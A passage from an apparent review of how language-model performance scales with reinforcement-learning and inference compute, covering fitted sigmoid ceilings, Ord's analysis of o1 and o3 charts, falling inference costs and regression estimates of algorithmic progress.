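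The paper is inconsistent about some other choices. Its abstract says that the data curriculum and the method for training on slightly outdated attempts mainly affect speed. But dropping problems that the model had already mastered raised the baseline recipe's ceiling, and an appendix says that PipelineRL also shifts the ceiling. The finished recipe may be robust enough that removing any one of these improvements does not lower its ceiling much.

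A low fitted ceiling can therefore result from a fault in the recipe. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 percent of its responses were hitting the length limit. Its fit also has only around 15 measurements to determine three constants, because the team usually ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours and tested the model about every 150 GPU-hours after that.

### When the slower method wins

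Longer responses and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The next table shows pass rates calculated from the fitted constants for the two response limits, assuming for illustration that both runs start at 0.35.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | 14,000-token limit | 32,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.478 | 0.366 |
| 10,000 | 0.593 | 0.481 |
| 30,000 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.640 |

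At 10,000 GPU-hours, the run with the shorter limit leads by 11 points. The curves cross just after 30,000 GPU-hours, and at 100,000 the other run leads by 3 points. The crossing moves to about 40,000 GPU-hours if both runs are assumed to start at a score of 0.20, and to about 24,000 if they are assumed to start at 0.45.

No single efficiency factor can describe these two methods, because the run with the longer limit takes about 3.5 times as much compute to reach 0.55, but the other run can never reach 0.62. The two curves are almost equally steep, so nearly all of the longer-limit run's early delay comes from its later midpoint.

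A developer who compares methods only in small pilot runs could therefore choose the wrong one for a large run. Khatri and colleagues recommend raising the ceiling first and improving speed second. That makes sense for a developer with a very large compute budget, but in this example one with only 10,000 GPU-hours would do better with the shorter limit.

Batch size also affected how well the gains carried over to other tests. On outside benchmarks, runs with smaller batches stopped improving early, even though their pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. Runs with larger batches avoided this early plateau.

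### Which curve predicts the ceiling

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours and a batch size of 2,048. Khatri and colleagues fitted both the sigmoid and a power law of the kind common in pretraining to parts of this run, then compared the ceilings. The power law is R = A − D/C^B, where D is another fitted constant.

| GPU-hours used in the fit | Ceiling from power law | Ceiling from sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
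| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The power law predicted a perfect score when fitted to one range and 0.74 when fitted to the other, while the sigmoid gave the same prediction for both.

The power law has the wrong shape at the start. On a logarithmic compute axis, it is steepest at the beginning and flattens from there, whereas the real run kept getting steeper until its midpoint at about 11,000 GPU-hours. The closest fit is therefore a nearly straight line that levels off much too late. Far beyond the midpoint, the two formulas become almost identical, so a power law fitted only to the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours gave the right ceiling, but by then the run had already made most of its gain.

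This is good evidence for using a sigmoid when a fit includes the early part of a run, but weaker evidence that researchers can predict a ceiling long before they reach it. According to the fitted constants, the largest run had made 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent by 100,000. If it started at 0.35, the second 50,000 GPU-hours added about 0.014. A forecast of no improvement over that period would have been off by less than the 0.02 margin of error.

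The team's other extrapolations have the same limitation. They fitted a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of the standard ScaleRL run and predicted its results at 16,000. For the larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 and predicted 45,000. Both runs had already made about 90 percent of their total gain when the prediction began. These tests do show that the recipe remains stable, which matters because several other recipes broke down in longer training.

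The team also restricted the fit to ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0 whatever the data. The fitted ceiling of 0.645 is well inside that range, so the limits probably did not cause it. But the search also required a midpoint below 40,000 GPU-hours, which ruled out curves that make most of their gain after that point.

Using all 100,000 GPU-hours moved the ceiling from 0.645 to 0.655. For a model with a pass rate of 0.64, this small change would triple the remaining room for improvement, from 0.005 to 0.015.

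### Sigmoid or log-linear

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares the sigmoid with a log-linear curve, which has no ceiling. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model once on 48,000 maths problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute.

Both curves fitted the first 200 steps well, but neither was consistently better at predicting the later steps. The maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The mixed run began to level off, and the sigmoid better predicted its average score and its results on maths and planning benchmarks. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable than those for maths.

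The two forecasts were sometimes too close to tell apart. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems. Using the constants fitted to training steps, the sigmoid predicts a score of 36.0 percent on it for the maths-only run at step 350, and the log-linear curve predicts 38.2 percent. For the mixed run, the sigmoid predicts 45.5 percent and the log-linear curve predicts 54.9 percent. The mixed run had improved faster per tenfold increase in compute over the first 200 steps, but this did not mean it would keep improving for longer.

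The fitted ceilings were often unreliable. For the maths-only run on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the fit returned a ceiling of 100 percent, the highest value allowed, with a midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours. The model scored 35.3 percent at step 200. Some ceilings also depended heavily on how the researchers measured compute:

| Mixed run on LiveCodeBench | Fitted ceiling | Room left after step 200 |
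|---|---|---|
| Compute measured in GPU-hours | 48.5% | 11.8 points |
| Compute measured in training steps | 38.0% | 1.3 points |

The scores are the same in both rows. Later steps take more GPU-hours because the model's responses become longer, so changing the unit stretches the horizontal axis unevenly. That alone changed the forecast from substantial further progress to almost none. The researchers warn that their fitted ceilings do not establish long-run limits.

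The paper also offers a theory of why both curves fit. In its model, a language model first chooses a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that only the first step is still improving, and let u be the probability of choosing a valid strategy. For a single training problem, u then changes with training time C at a rate proportional to

[u(1 − u)]^2.

Progress is slow when u is close to 0, because the model rarely does anything that earns a reward, and when u is close to 1, because little remains to correct. As u approaches 1, the chance of choosing an invalid strategy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/C, so a log-linear trend can only be temporary in this mathematical model.

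The paper proves that a sigmoid and a log-linear curve both closely approximate the exact solution over a short range, though neither matches it exactly. Halving the range cuts the maximum error to about a quarter. The main text puts the error below 1 percent when u rises by up to 30 percentage points. But in an appendix example where u rises from 65 to 95 percent, the theory guarantees only that the sigmoid is within 4.9 points and the log-linear curve within 1.75. The theory explains why it is easy to fit part of a run well, but not which curve a developer should extend.

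Ceilings were hard to estimate in both *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). The second paper relates the returns from reinforcement learning to the pretraining that came before it, and it starts from the same sigmoid. Its runs were too short to determine the ceiling, A, because many different values would have fitted about equally well. The researchers therefore fitted a log-linear curve to the range they had measured and did not estimate the ceiling.

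A third curve, the single exponential, levels off faster than the sigmoid. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives it from a simplified model of training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each extra unit of training removes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the plateau. If 10 percent of the total gain remains, doubling the training leaves 1 percent on the exponential curve but about 3 percent on a sigmoid with B = 1.9. The theory treats the plateau as a fixed point, where further training no longer changes the reward.

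Some runs do not follow any of these curves. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), sigmoids described most runs, but not the unstable ones. For those, the researchers defined the ceiling as the best score observed, either within the compute budget or before performance collapsed. This is a reasonable fallback, but comparing an observed peak with an extrapolated limit can favour the run whose limit was extrapolated.

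### What can raise a fitted ceiling

Khatri and colleagues define their ceiling for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Changing the model is enough to raise it. Their larger model had a fitted ceiling of 0.710 and outperformed the smaller model using one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This fraction excludes the extra pretraining the larger model needed.

A developer with a growing budget would normally use bigger models as well as longer runs. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in training compute. If each larger model has a higher ceiling, the best achievable score can keep rising even though each run levels off. Similarly, in the pretraining sweep with a fixed amount of text, loss approached a limit, but a better split of the budget could bring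 it lower.

New training problems can raise the ceiling too. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They started with 3,323 problems. For each problem the model had not yet solved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related one for it to practise on. A third copy scored these easier problems for relevance and clarity. Without this scoring, the second copy came to write long, convoluted problems that did not help.

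Bailey and colleagues fitted the same sigmoid to the share of the original problems that the model had solved at least once. Their method passed the fitted ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own fitted ceiling was 7 percent higher. Dropping parts of the data moved the fitted ceilings by only about 1.1 percent, so the choice of measurements is unlikely to explain the difference. They still treat the fits as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can observe a true ceiling.

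Their results also show that a good recipe for one task may not suit another. CISPO, the loss function that Khatri's team preferred, did worst of the three reinforcement-learning baselines on the proofs. The model's attempts became too similar, which left it little chance of finding new solutions.

After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model because it had trained on these same problems and made eight attempts at each in every round, or about 1,600 per problem.

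The number of attempts can also change whether reinforcement learning appears to help. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, maths training raised Qwen3's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 15.7 to 33.5 percent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90 to 83 percent. The drop came from two problems, one of which the original model had solved only three times and the other only once, so it could easily be chance. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

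How developers divide their compute can also matter. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and later fine-tuning, merging several shorter runs kept improving performance after one long run had levelled off.

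## Tests that vary inference compute: what happens when only training is counted

A trained model can score higher on the same test without further training if it reasons for longer or makes more attempts at each question. Both use more inference compute, an approach called inference scaling. Many scaling charts show only training compute on the horizontal axis, so a gain from longer reasoning looks like a gain from training.

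Suppose a developer releases three versions of a model with 100 billion parameters. Version A has only pretraining. Versions B and C add reinforcement learning (RL), which teaches the model to use long reasoning well. To keep the example simple, assume that RL doesn't improve answers of 1,000 tokens and that, after RL, each tenfold increase in answer length adds 20 points.

| Version | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per answer | Score at 1,000 tokens | Score as released |
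|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 × 10^25 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 1.01 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 1.10 × 10^25 | 100,000 | 30 | 70 |

On an accurate chart of released scores against training compute, 10 percent more training appears to add 40 points, a rate of almost 1,000 points per tenfold increase. An equally accurate chart of scores at 1,000 tokens shows that performance has plateaued and the average return per training FLOP is falling.

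Adding inference to the axis helps only if we know how much people use the model. At about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, version A uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP per answer and version C uses 2 × 10^16. Over a billion answers, version C uses about 3 times as much total compute as version A, and the return is 83 points per tenfold increase in total compute. Over ten billion answers, it uses about 18 times as much, and the return falls to 32 points. As use grows further, the return approaches 20 points, which is the return on inference compute alone.

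### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

In an analysis published on 3 October 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects using Epoch AI's benchmark data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This was Anthropic's first reasoning model, meaning a model trained with RL to write out long chains of thought. Ord assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

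Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against its number of output tokens, on a logarithmic axis, and the scores fell close to a straight line. He then found the point on that line at the base model's output length. The difference between the score at that point and the base model's actual score is the gain from training with length held fixed. He attributed the rest of the improvement, from that point to the longest outputs, to inference scaling.

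| Benchmark | Gain at the base model's length | Gain from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice maths competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested a roughly even split. They measured the effect of training by turning off the reasoning model's thinking mode, but its chain of thought was still about twice as long as the base model's. Ord's method corrects for that difference. His choice of base model is a guess, but if Anthropic had also improved the base model in the meantime, RL would have contributed even less than he estimated.

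The percentages also depend on whether one adds the RL or the longer reasoning first. On MATH, the longest outputs were about 30 times as long as the base model's. Without RL, the base model would probably have gained much less from that extra length. If it had gained nothing, removing the RL would lose all 34 points and removing the long reasoning would lose 28, so most of the gain needed both. The 82 percent is best read as the share of the gain that requires extra inference compute on every question.

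### The o1 and o3 charts

Later that month, Ord (2025) asked in *How Well Does RL Scale?* what developers get from adding more RL. His main evidence was a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One panel plots accuracy on AIME problems against RL training compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from both horizontal axes, but Ord reads each as a logarithmic axis covering a factor of about 100.

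In the inference panel, accuracy rises from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute. In the training panel, it rises from about 33 to 66 percent, at roughly half the slope. At half the slope, going from 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times the RL compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute. Ord found the same inference slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for several OpenAI models on a puzzle benchmark, though he notes that accuracy levels off below 80 percent for some other combinations of model and test.

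A second chart, from the launch of OpenAI's o3, shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grows 10,000-fold across o1 and o3.

Ord could estimate the slopes without knowing how much compute OpenAI had used, because a slope on a logarithmic axis depends only on ratios. He did need to know how many tenfold steps each axis covered, and small errors there change his estimate a lot. Taken literally, a rise from 33 to 66 percent over a factor of 100 implies that the full climb takes about 4,300 times the RL compute, and the o3 chart implies about 7,400. If the training panel really covered a factor of 50 or 200, the 4,300 would become about 1,200 or 15,000. The charts support the claim that RL compute had to grow far more than inference compute for the same gain, but not the exact figure of 10,000.

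The training panel may also include some inference scaling. In a comment on his essay, Ord notes that DeepSeek R1's answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during its RL training. If o1's answers grew too, part of the rise in the training panel came from longer reasoning, and training alone contributed less than the slope suggests.

Ord checked his ratio against later models. If ten times the RL compute is worth about three times the inference, o1 should need about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much RL training as o1. OpenAI's charts show roughly that, and they also show o3 needing about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. But Ord inferred GPT-5's tenfold increase in RL training from the pattern itself, so the GPT-5 comparison cannot confirm the ratio. The later models may also have improved in ways unrelated to RL.

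### Why the cheap gains from RL could end

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. He cites estimates that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, matching it would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. The exponent in that figure is the product of two rough estimates, so a modest error in either could change the figure by a factor of ten or more.

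Even so, the first gains from RL took little extra compute because developers started with so little RL. In the next table, every tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15 points, half of the 30 points Ord read off the inference panel.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Points per tenfold increase in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
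| 10% | 1.10 | 405 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 58 |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 20 |

The RL curve stays straight in this example, but the return on total training compute falls by 95 percent because RL's share of the total is no longer negligible. Someone who saw only total training compute could wrongly conclude that RL had stopped working well.

Ord believed that xAI had reached the 100 percent row with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He concluded that a further tenfold increase might still be worthwhile, but that after it RL could no longer be scaled cheaply, leaving inference as the main way to improve performance with more compute. His evidence about Grok 4 was a bar chart from its launch video, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that this chart has no numbers either.

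### Objections and Ord's replies

In the LessWrong discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, one reader objected that RL matters most for tasks that extra inference cannot solve. The reader argued that GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both have the same very large inference budget, so training must have raised the level at which the inference curve flattens. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive and said that most of its benefit comes this way. But he argued that the developer pays for RL only once, while someone must also pay for the longer reasoning every time the model uses it.

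The reader found this less controversial and expected customers to pay more as models took on longer and more valuable tasks. Ord doubted that most consumers would. Many pay around $1 a day for AI, and he thought $10 a day was near the limit for most people in the near future. Inference per question could then grow about tenfold. After that, it could grow only as fast as efficiency improved, which he estimated at roughly threefold a year. He accepted that businesses might pay far more for some uses, such as coding.

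Another commenter, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, found a gap in Ord's explanation for RL's weak scaling. Ord had linked the weak scaling to how little a model learns from each unit of RL compute, less than a ten-thousandth of the information that predicting text provides. But if RL were less efficient by a constant factor, its curve would only shift to the right on a logarithmic axis. The curve becomes shallower only if the inefficiency grows during training.

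Ord conceded the point, and the two of them worked out how longer answers could have this effect. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the longer answers halve its slope against the logarithm of compute. Jacob noted that developers could avoid some of this loss by controlling answer length. He expected RL to need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, rather than three times as many. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute, rather than a million times.

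In a February 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum page for Ord's essay, another critic, Peter, argued that public comparisons mix changes to the base model, the later training and the test settings. He said that isolating the effect of RL would require testing several generations of models with the same token budgets. He also argued that inference can become training, because developers can select a model's best long answers and train the next model on them.

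Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL works largely by making longer outputs useful, but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training bill. It cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much smaller budgets than o1 or o3. If better methods doubled the slope in Ord's training panel, RL and inference would each need about a hundredfold increase in compute for the same gain, at least until scores neared a ceiling.

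Inference scaling may weaken too. In a later comment, Ord noted that the usual curves stop short of the longest context windows (the amount of text a model can work with at once), such as GPT-5.6 Sol's million tokens. A model that fills its window has to compress its earlier reasoning to make room, and Ord guesses that the curve would then become slightly less steep.

### What a given score costs

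Epoch AI also objects that an inference bill doesn't stay high, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls quickly. Developers can train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them on cheaper hardware. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27 percent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold each year, but warns that this trend may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in other work.

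Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same range in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a mock AIME, and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. With only 13 data points, the SWE-bench estimate has a 90 percent interval that runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall.

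Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both trends can hold. Suppose inference becomes ten times cheaper in a year, but a slightly higher score requires 100 times as much of it. Reaching the new record then costs ten times as much as reaching the old one did a year earlier, even though the old score now costs only a tenth as much to match.

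They also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant price. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose about 3.7-fold a year before adjusting for price and about twofold after. Roughly half the progress, measured in log odds, therefore coincided with higher spending on inference. The adjustment made much less difference on the mock AIME. It made no difference on GPQA Diamond when they looked only at the seven record-setting models, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

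Prices are an imperfect measure of compute because they also reflect profit margins and competition. To reduce this problem, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep margins low. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

### Tokens, benchmark runs and tasks

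Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He combined about 21,000 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and modelled price as a function of capability and month, so the monthly changes measure how the price of a token changed at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval, 10 to 59 percent), which is a 1.7-fold fall a year.

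Zhu couldn't establish any decline in the price per completed task, but this doesn't contradict a study by Emberson and Roodman, which found that the cost of completing tasks fell 13-fold a year. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. His task data also covered just 14 of the 87 models in their study.

The choice of unit can reverse a trend. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine while the total cost fell by a factor of three, so the price per token rose about threefold even though the run became cheaper. Reasoning models often create the opposite problem, because their tokens can be cheap but their answers use many of them. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are lower than those of an earlier Epoch AI study, which found that token prices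 fell 9- to 900-fold per year.

The difference in units alone cannot explain why Zhu found a slower decline than Gundlach and colleagues. If answers are getting longer, Zhu's price per token should fall faster than Gundlach and colleagues' price per run. The choice of models probably matters more, since Zhu averaged over models across the market while Gundlach and colleagues followed the best value at each score. But even the cheapest models above a fixed capability threshold fell in price by only 37 to 57 percent a year in Zhu's data, depending on the threshold. The studies also cover different periods, and Zhu's main index shows no decline from January to July 2026.

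These rates give very different estimates of how long the extra cost of inference lasts. Suppose a new ability requires 30 times as much inference as a short answer, like the longest MATH answers in Ord's analysis. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, then in about 18 months to two years that ability will cost what a short answer costs now. At Zhu's rate, with the number of tokens unchanged, it would take nearly seven years.

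*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks. If a model does a task that would take a person ten times as long, and uses ten times as many tokens, its cost per task rises tenfold but its cost relative to human labour stays the same. In a related analysis, Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost roughly 3 percent as much as a person on tasks they complete successfully about half the time, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer.

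## Comparisons across released models: more compute or better use of it

A controlled sweep measures how much one training recipe gains from more compute. OpenAI changed both the compute and the recipe between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a sweep can't show how much each contributed to the progress. To separate the two, researchers compare released models from many developers. This evidence is observational because nobody assigned the compute budgets or release dates at random, and the models also differ in their data, later training and answer length.

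### What the regression estimates

The usual tool is a regression, here a curve fit that uses release date as well as compute. A typical formula is

P = a + k·ln C + h·t

where P is performance, C is training compute and t is the release date in years. The constant k measures movement along a curve, the gain from using more compute with the same recipe. The constant h measures the yearly gain at fixed compute. Researchers usually credit that gain to better recipes and convert it into compute efficiency. One year of improvement is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(h/k), so a score that took 100 units of compute one year takes 100/e^(h/k) units the next.

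The date term captures everything that improved over time except the recorded training compute, including better data but also longer reasoning at test time and training on questions that resemble the benchmark. The common name for the result, "algorithmic progress", is therefore imprecise.

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Random errors in those estimates weaken the measured relationship between compute and performance, which makes the estimate of k too low. If compute has risen over time, some of its effect then shows up in the regression as an effect of the date, and the estimated efficiency gain is too high.

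### Why compute and date are hard to separate

Suppose the leading models use ten times as much compute every two years and score 20 points higher each time. The first scores 100 with one unit of compute, and the fourth, six years later, scores 160 with 1,000 units. All three explanations below fit the four scores exactly.

| Explanation | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points per year at fixed compute | Efficiency gain per year | Predicted score in year 6 with 10 units |
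|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 20 | 0 | None | 120 |
| Half compute, half recipes | 10 | 5 | 3.2-fold | 140 |
| Mostly recipes | 5 | 7.5 | 32-fold | 150 |

A model well off the trend, such as one trained in year 6 with only 10 units of compute, would help to choose between the explanations, but more models on the same trend would not. The choice also matters for forecasts. If compute stopped growing, the score would stay flat under the first explanation and keep rising by 7.5 points a year under the third.

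In real data, a regression can estimate k and h because some models used more or less compute than the trend for their release date, but those few models largely determine the estimates. If the correlation between log compute and release date is 0.95, the standard errors on k and h are about three times as large as they would be with no correlation. At 0.99, they are seven times as large.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, estimated the efficiency gain at about 3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites that study when describing this correlation as a common problem in the field, and uses a different method to get around it.

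### A common scale for 179 models

A comparison over several years needs a measure that doesn't run out of room. Older benchmarks are too easy for new models, and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability q and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and chose the values that best predicted the scores with the formula

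score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(q − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks.

The formula fits equally well if one adds the same number to every capability and difficulty, or stretches the whole scale and shrinks the slopes to match. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Because the zero point and the unit are conventions, average return has no meaning on this scale. Neither convention affects the ratio h/k, so efficiency estimates remain meaningful.

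On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 at its highest reasoning setting. The best available capability rose by about 0.55 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

To separate the effect of compute from that of the recipe, Ho and colleagues estimated k from models that share a recipe but differ in compute. They had enough data for three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 to capability. They then subtracted k·ln C from each model's capability and used the remainder, b, as a measure of recipe quality. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

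The result depends heavily on which family supplies the slope.

| Family | Slope k | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Even a range of 1- to 50-fold may be too narrow, because the intervals reflect the scatter of b over time but not the error in a slope fitted to four models.

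The share of progress that comes from better recipes depends much less on the choice of family than the efficiency factor does. Dividing the yearly gain at fixed compute by the total gain of 0.55 gives 47 percent with the Llama 2 slope, 54 percent with the average slope and 73 percent with the Llama 3.1 slope. These shares are approximate because the total covers a slightly different set of models. The efficiency factor varies more because k appears in the denominator of an exponent. The share is more useful for predicting the effect of a halt in compute growth. It suggests that progress would continue at roughly half to three quarters of its current pace, compared with the 44 percent implied by the growth rates that Ord used.

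### Matching an old model and beating the newest one

A 6-fold efficiency gain could mean that a developer can match last year's best model with a sixth of the compute. It could also mean that a developer using the same compute as last year's best model gets a model as good as the old recipe would have produced with six times as much. The two are equivalent in the regression because it assumes that the old and new curves are parallel.

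Catching up may well be easier than advancing the frontier. A developer who is behind can copy methods that others have tested, and can use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model's compute total doesn't include the larger model's training compute, so the small model looks more efficient than it is. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates for this reason.

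GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, has a capability of 1.66 on their scale, slightly above the GPT-4 of March 2023. If compute efficiency improved 6-fold a year, matching GPT-4 would by then have taken about a tenth of the original compute. But however much compute OpenAI saved, a model at GPT-4's level is little evidence of how well the same methods would work in a training run larger than any before it.

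Ho and colleagues made a second estimate that comes closer to measuring catching up. They followed the models with the highest b at each date rather than the most capable ones. A small model that does unusually well for its compute counts even if it is far from the frontier. The efficiency gain was about 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3- to 40-fold.

The difference between 6 and 9 is small next to the uncertainty in either figure. Choosing the highest b also favours models with underestimated compute and models that happen to suit the chosen benchmarks. As developers release more models each year, the luckiest will tend to look better even if recipes don't improve.

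### When efficiency depends on scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a better recipe raises b but does not change k. They note that progress could also change k, which might make the efficiency gain larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they did not have enough data to test this.

Suppose a new recipe raises k from 0.15 to 0.18, and the two recipes perform equally well at 10^20 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, each unit of compute used on the new recipe is equivalent to only 0.4 units used on the old one. This ratio rises to 2.5 at 10^22 FLOP and 10 at 10^25. An analyst's estimate of the gain therefore depends on the scale at which they compare the recipes, and an analyst who looked only at small models would conclude that the new recipe was worse.

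The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM network, for example, grew with scale. In a regression across models, the date term includes such a gain, even though part of it appeared only because compute budgets grew. A single annual rate of improvement therefore depends on the mix of model sizes in the data, and it could be badly wrong for a much smaller or larger run.

The evidence on newer recipes is thin. In the Llama data, the slope is lowest for the newest family, though we would expect the opposite if newer recipes benefited more from scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found fairly similar slopes for Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Neither result suggests that the curve is getting steeper among recent transformers. But the slopes in the example above differ by only a fifth, and a difference that small could easily go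 undetected with only a handful of models per family.

### From compute growth to task length

Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers find better recipes by running experiments, which also take compute. A slowdown in compute would then slow both terms of the regression.

The measure of performance here is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months.

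The model has four steps.

1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A·C, where C is training compute and A is the gain in efficiency.
2. Efficiency improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β)·E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises.
3. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.
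4. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, then

growth rate of Y = e·(1 + λ/β)·growth rate of total research compute

Here e is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute when the recipe stays the same. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, the model implies that e was constant and that the time horizon follows a power law in effective compute. If this continues, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

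Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, estimating most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They let each combination of family and benchmark start at its own level but fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95 percent.

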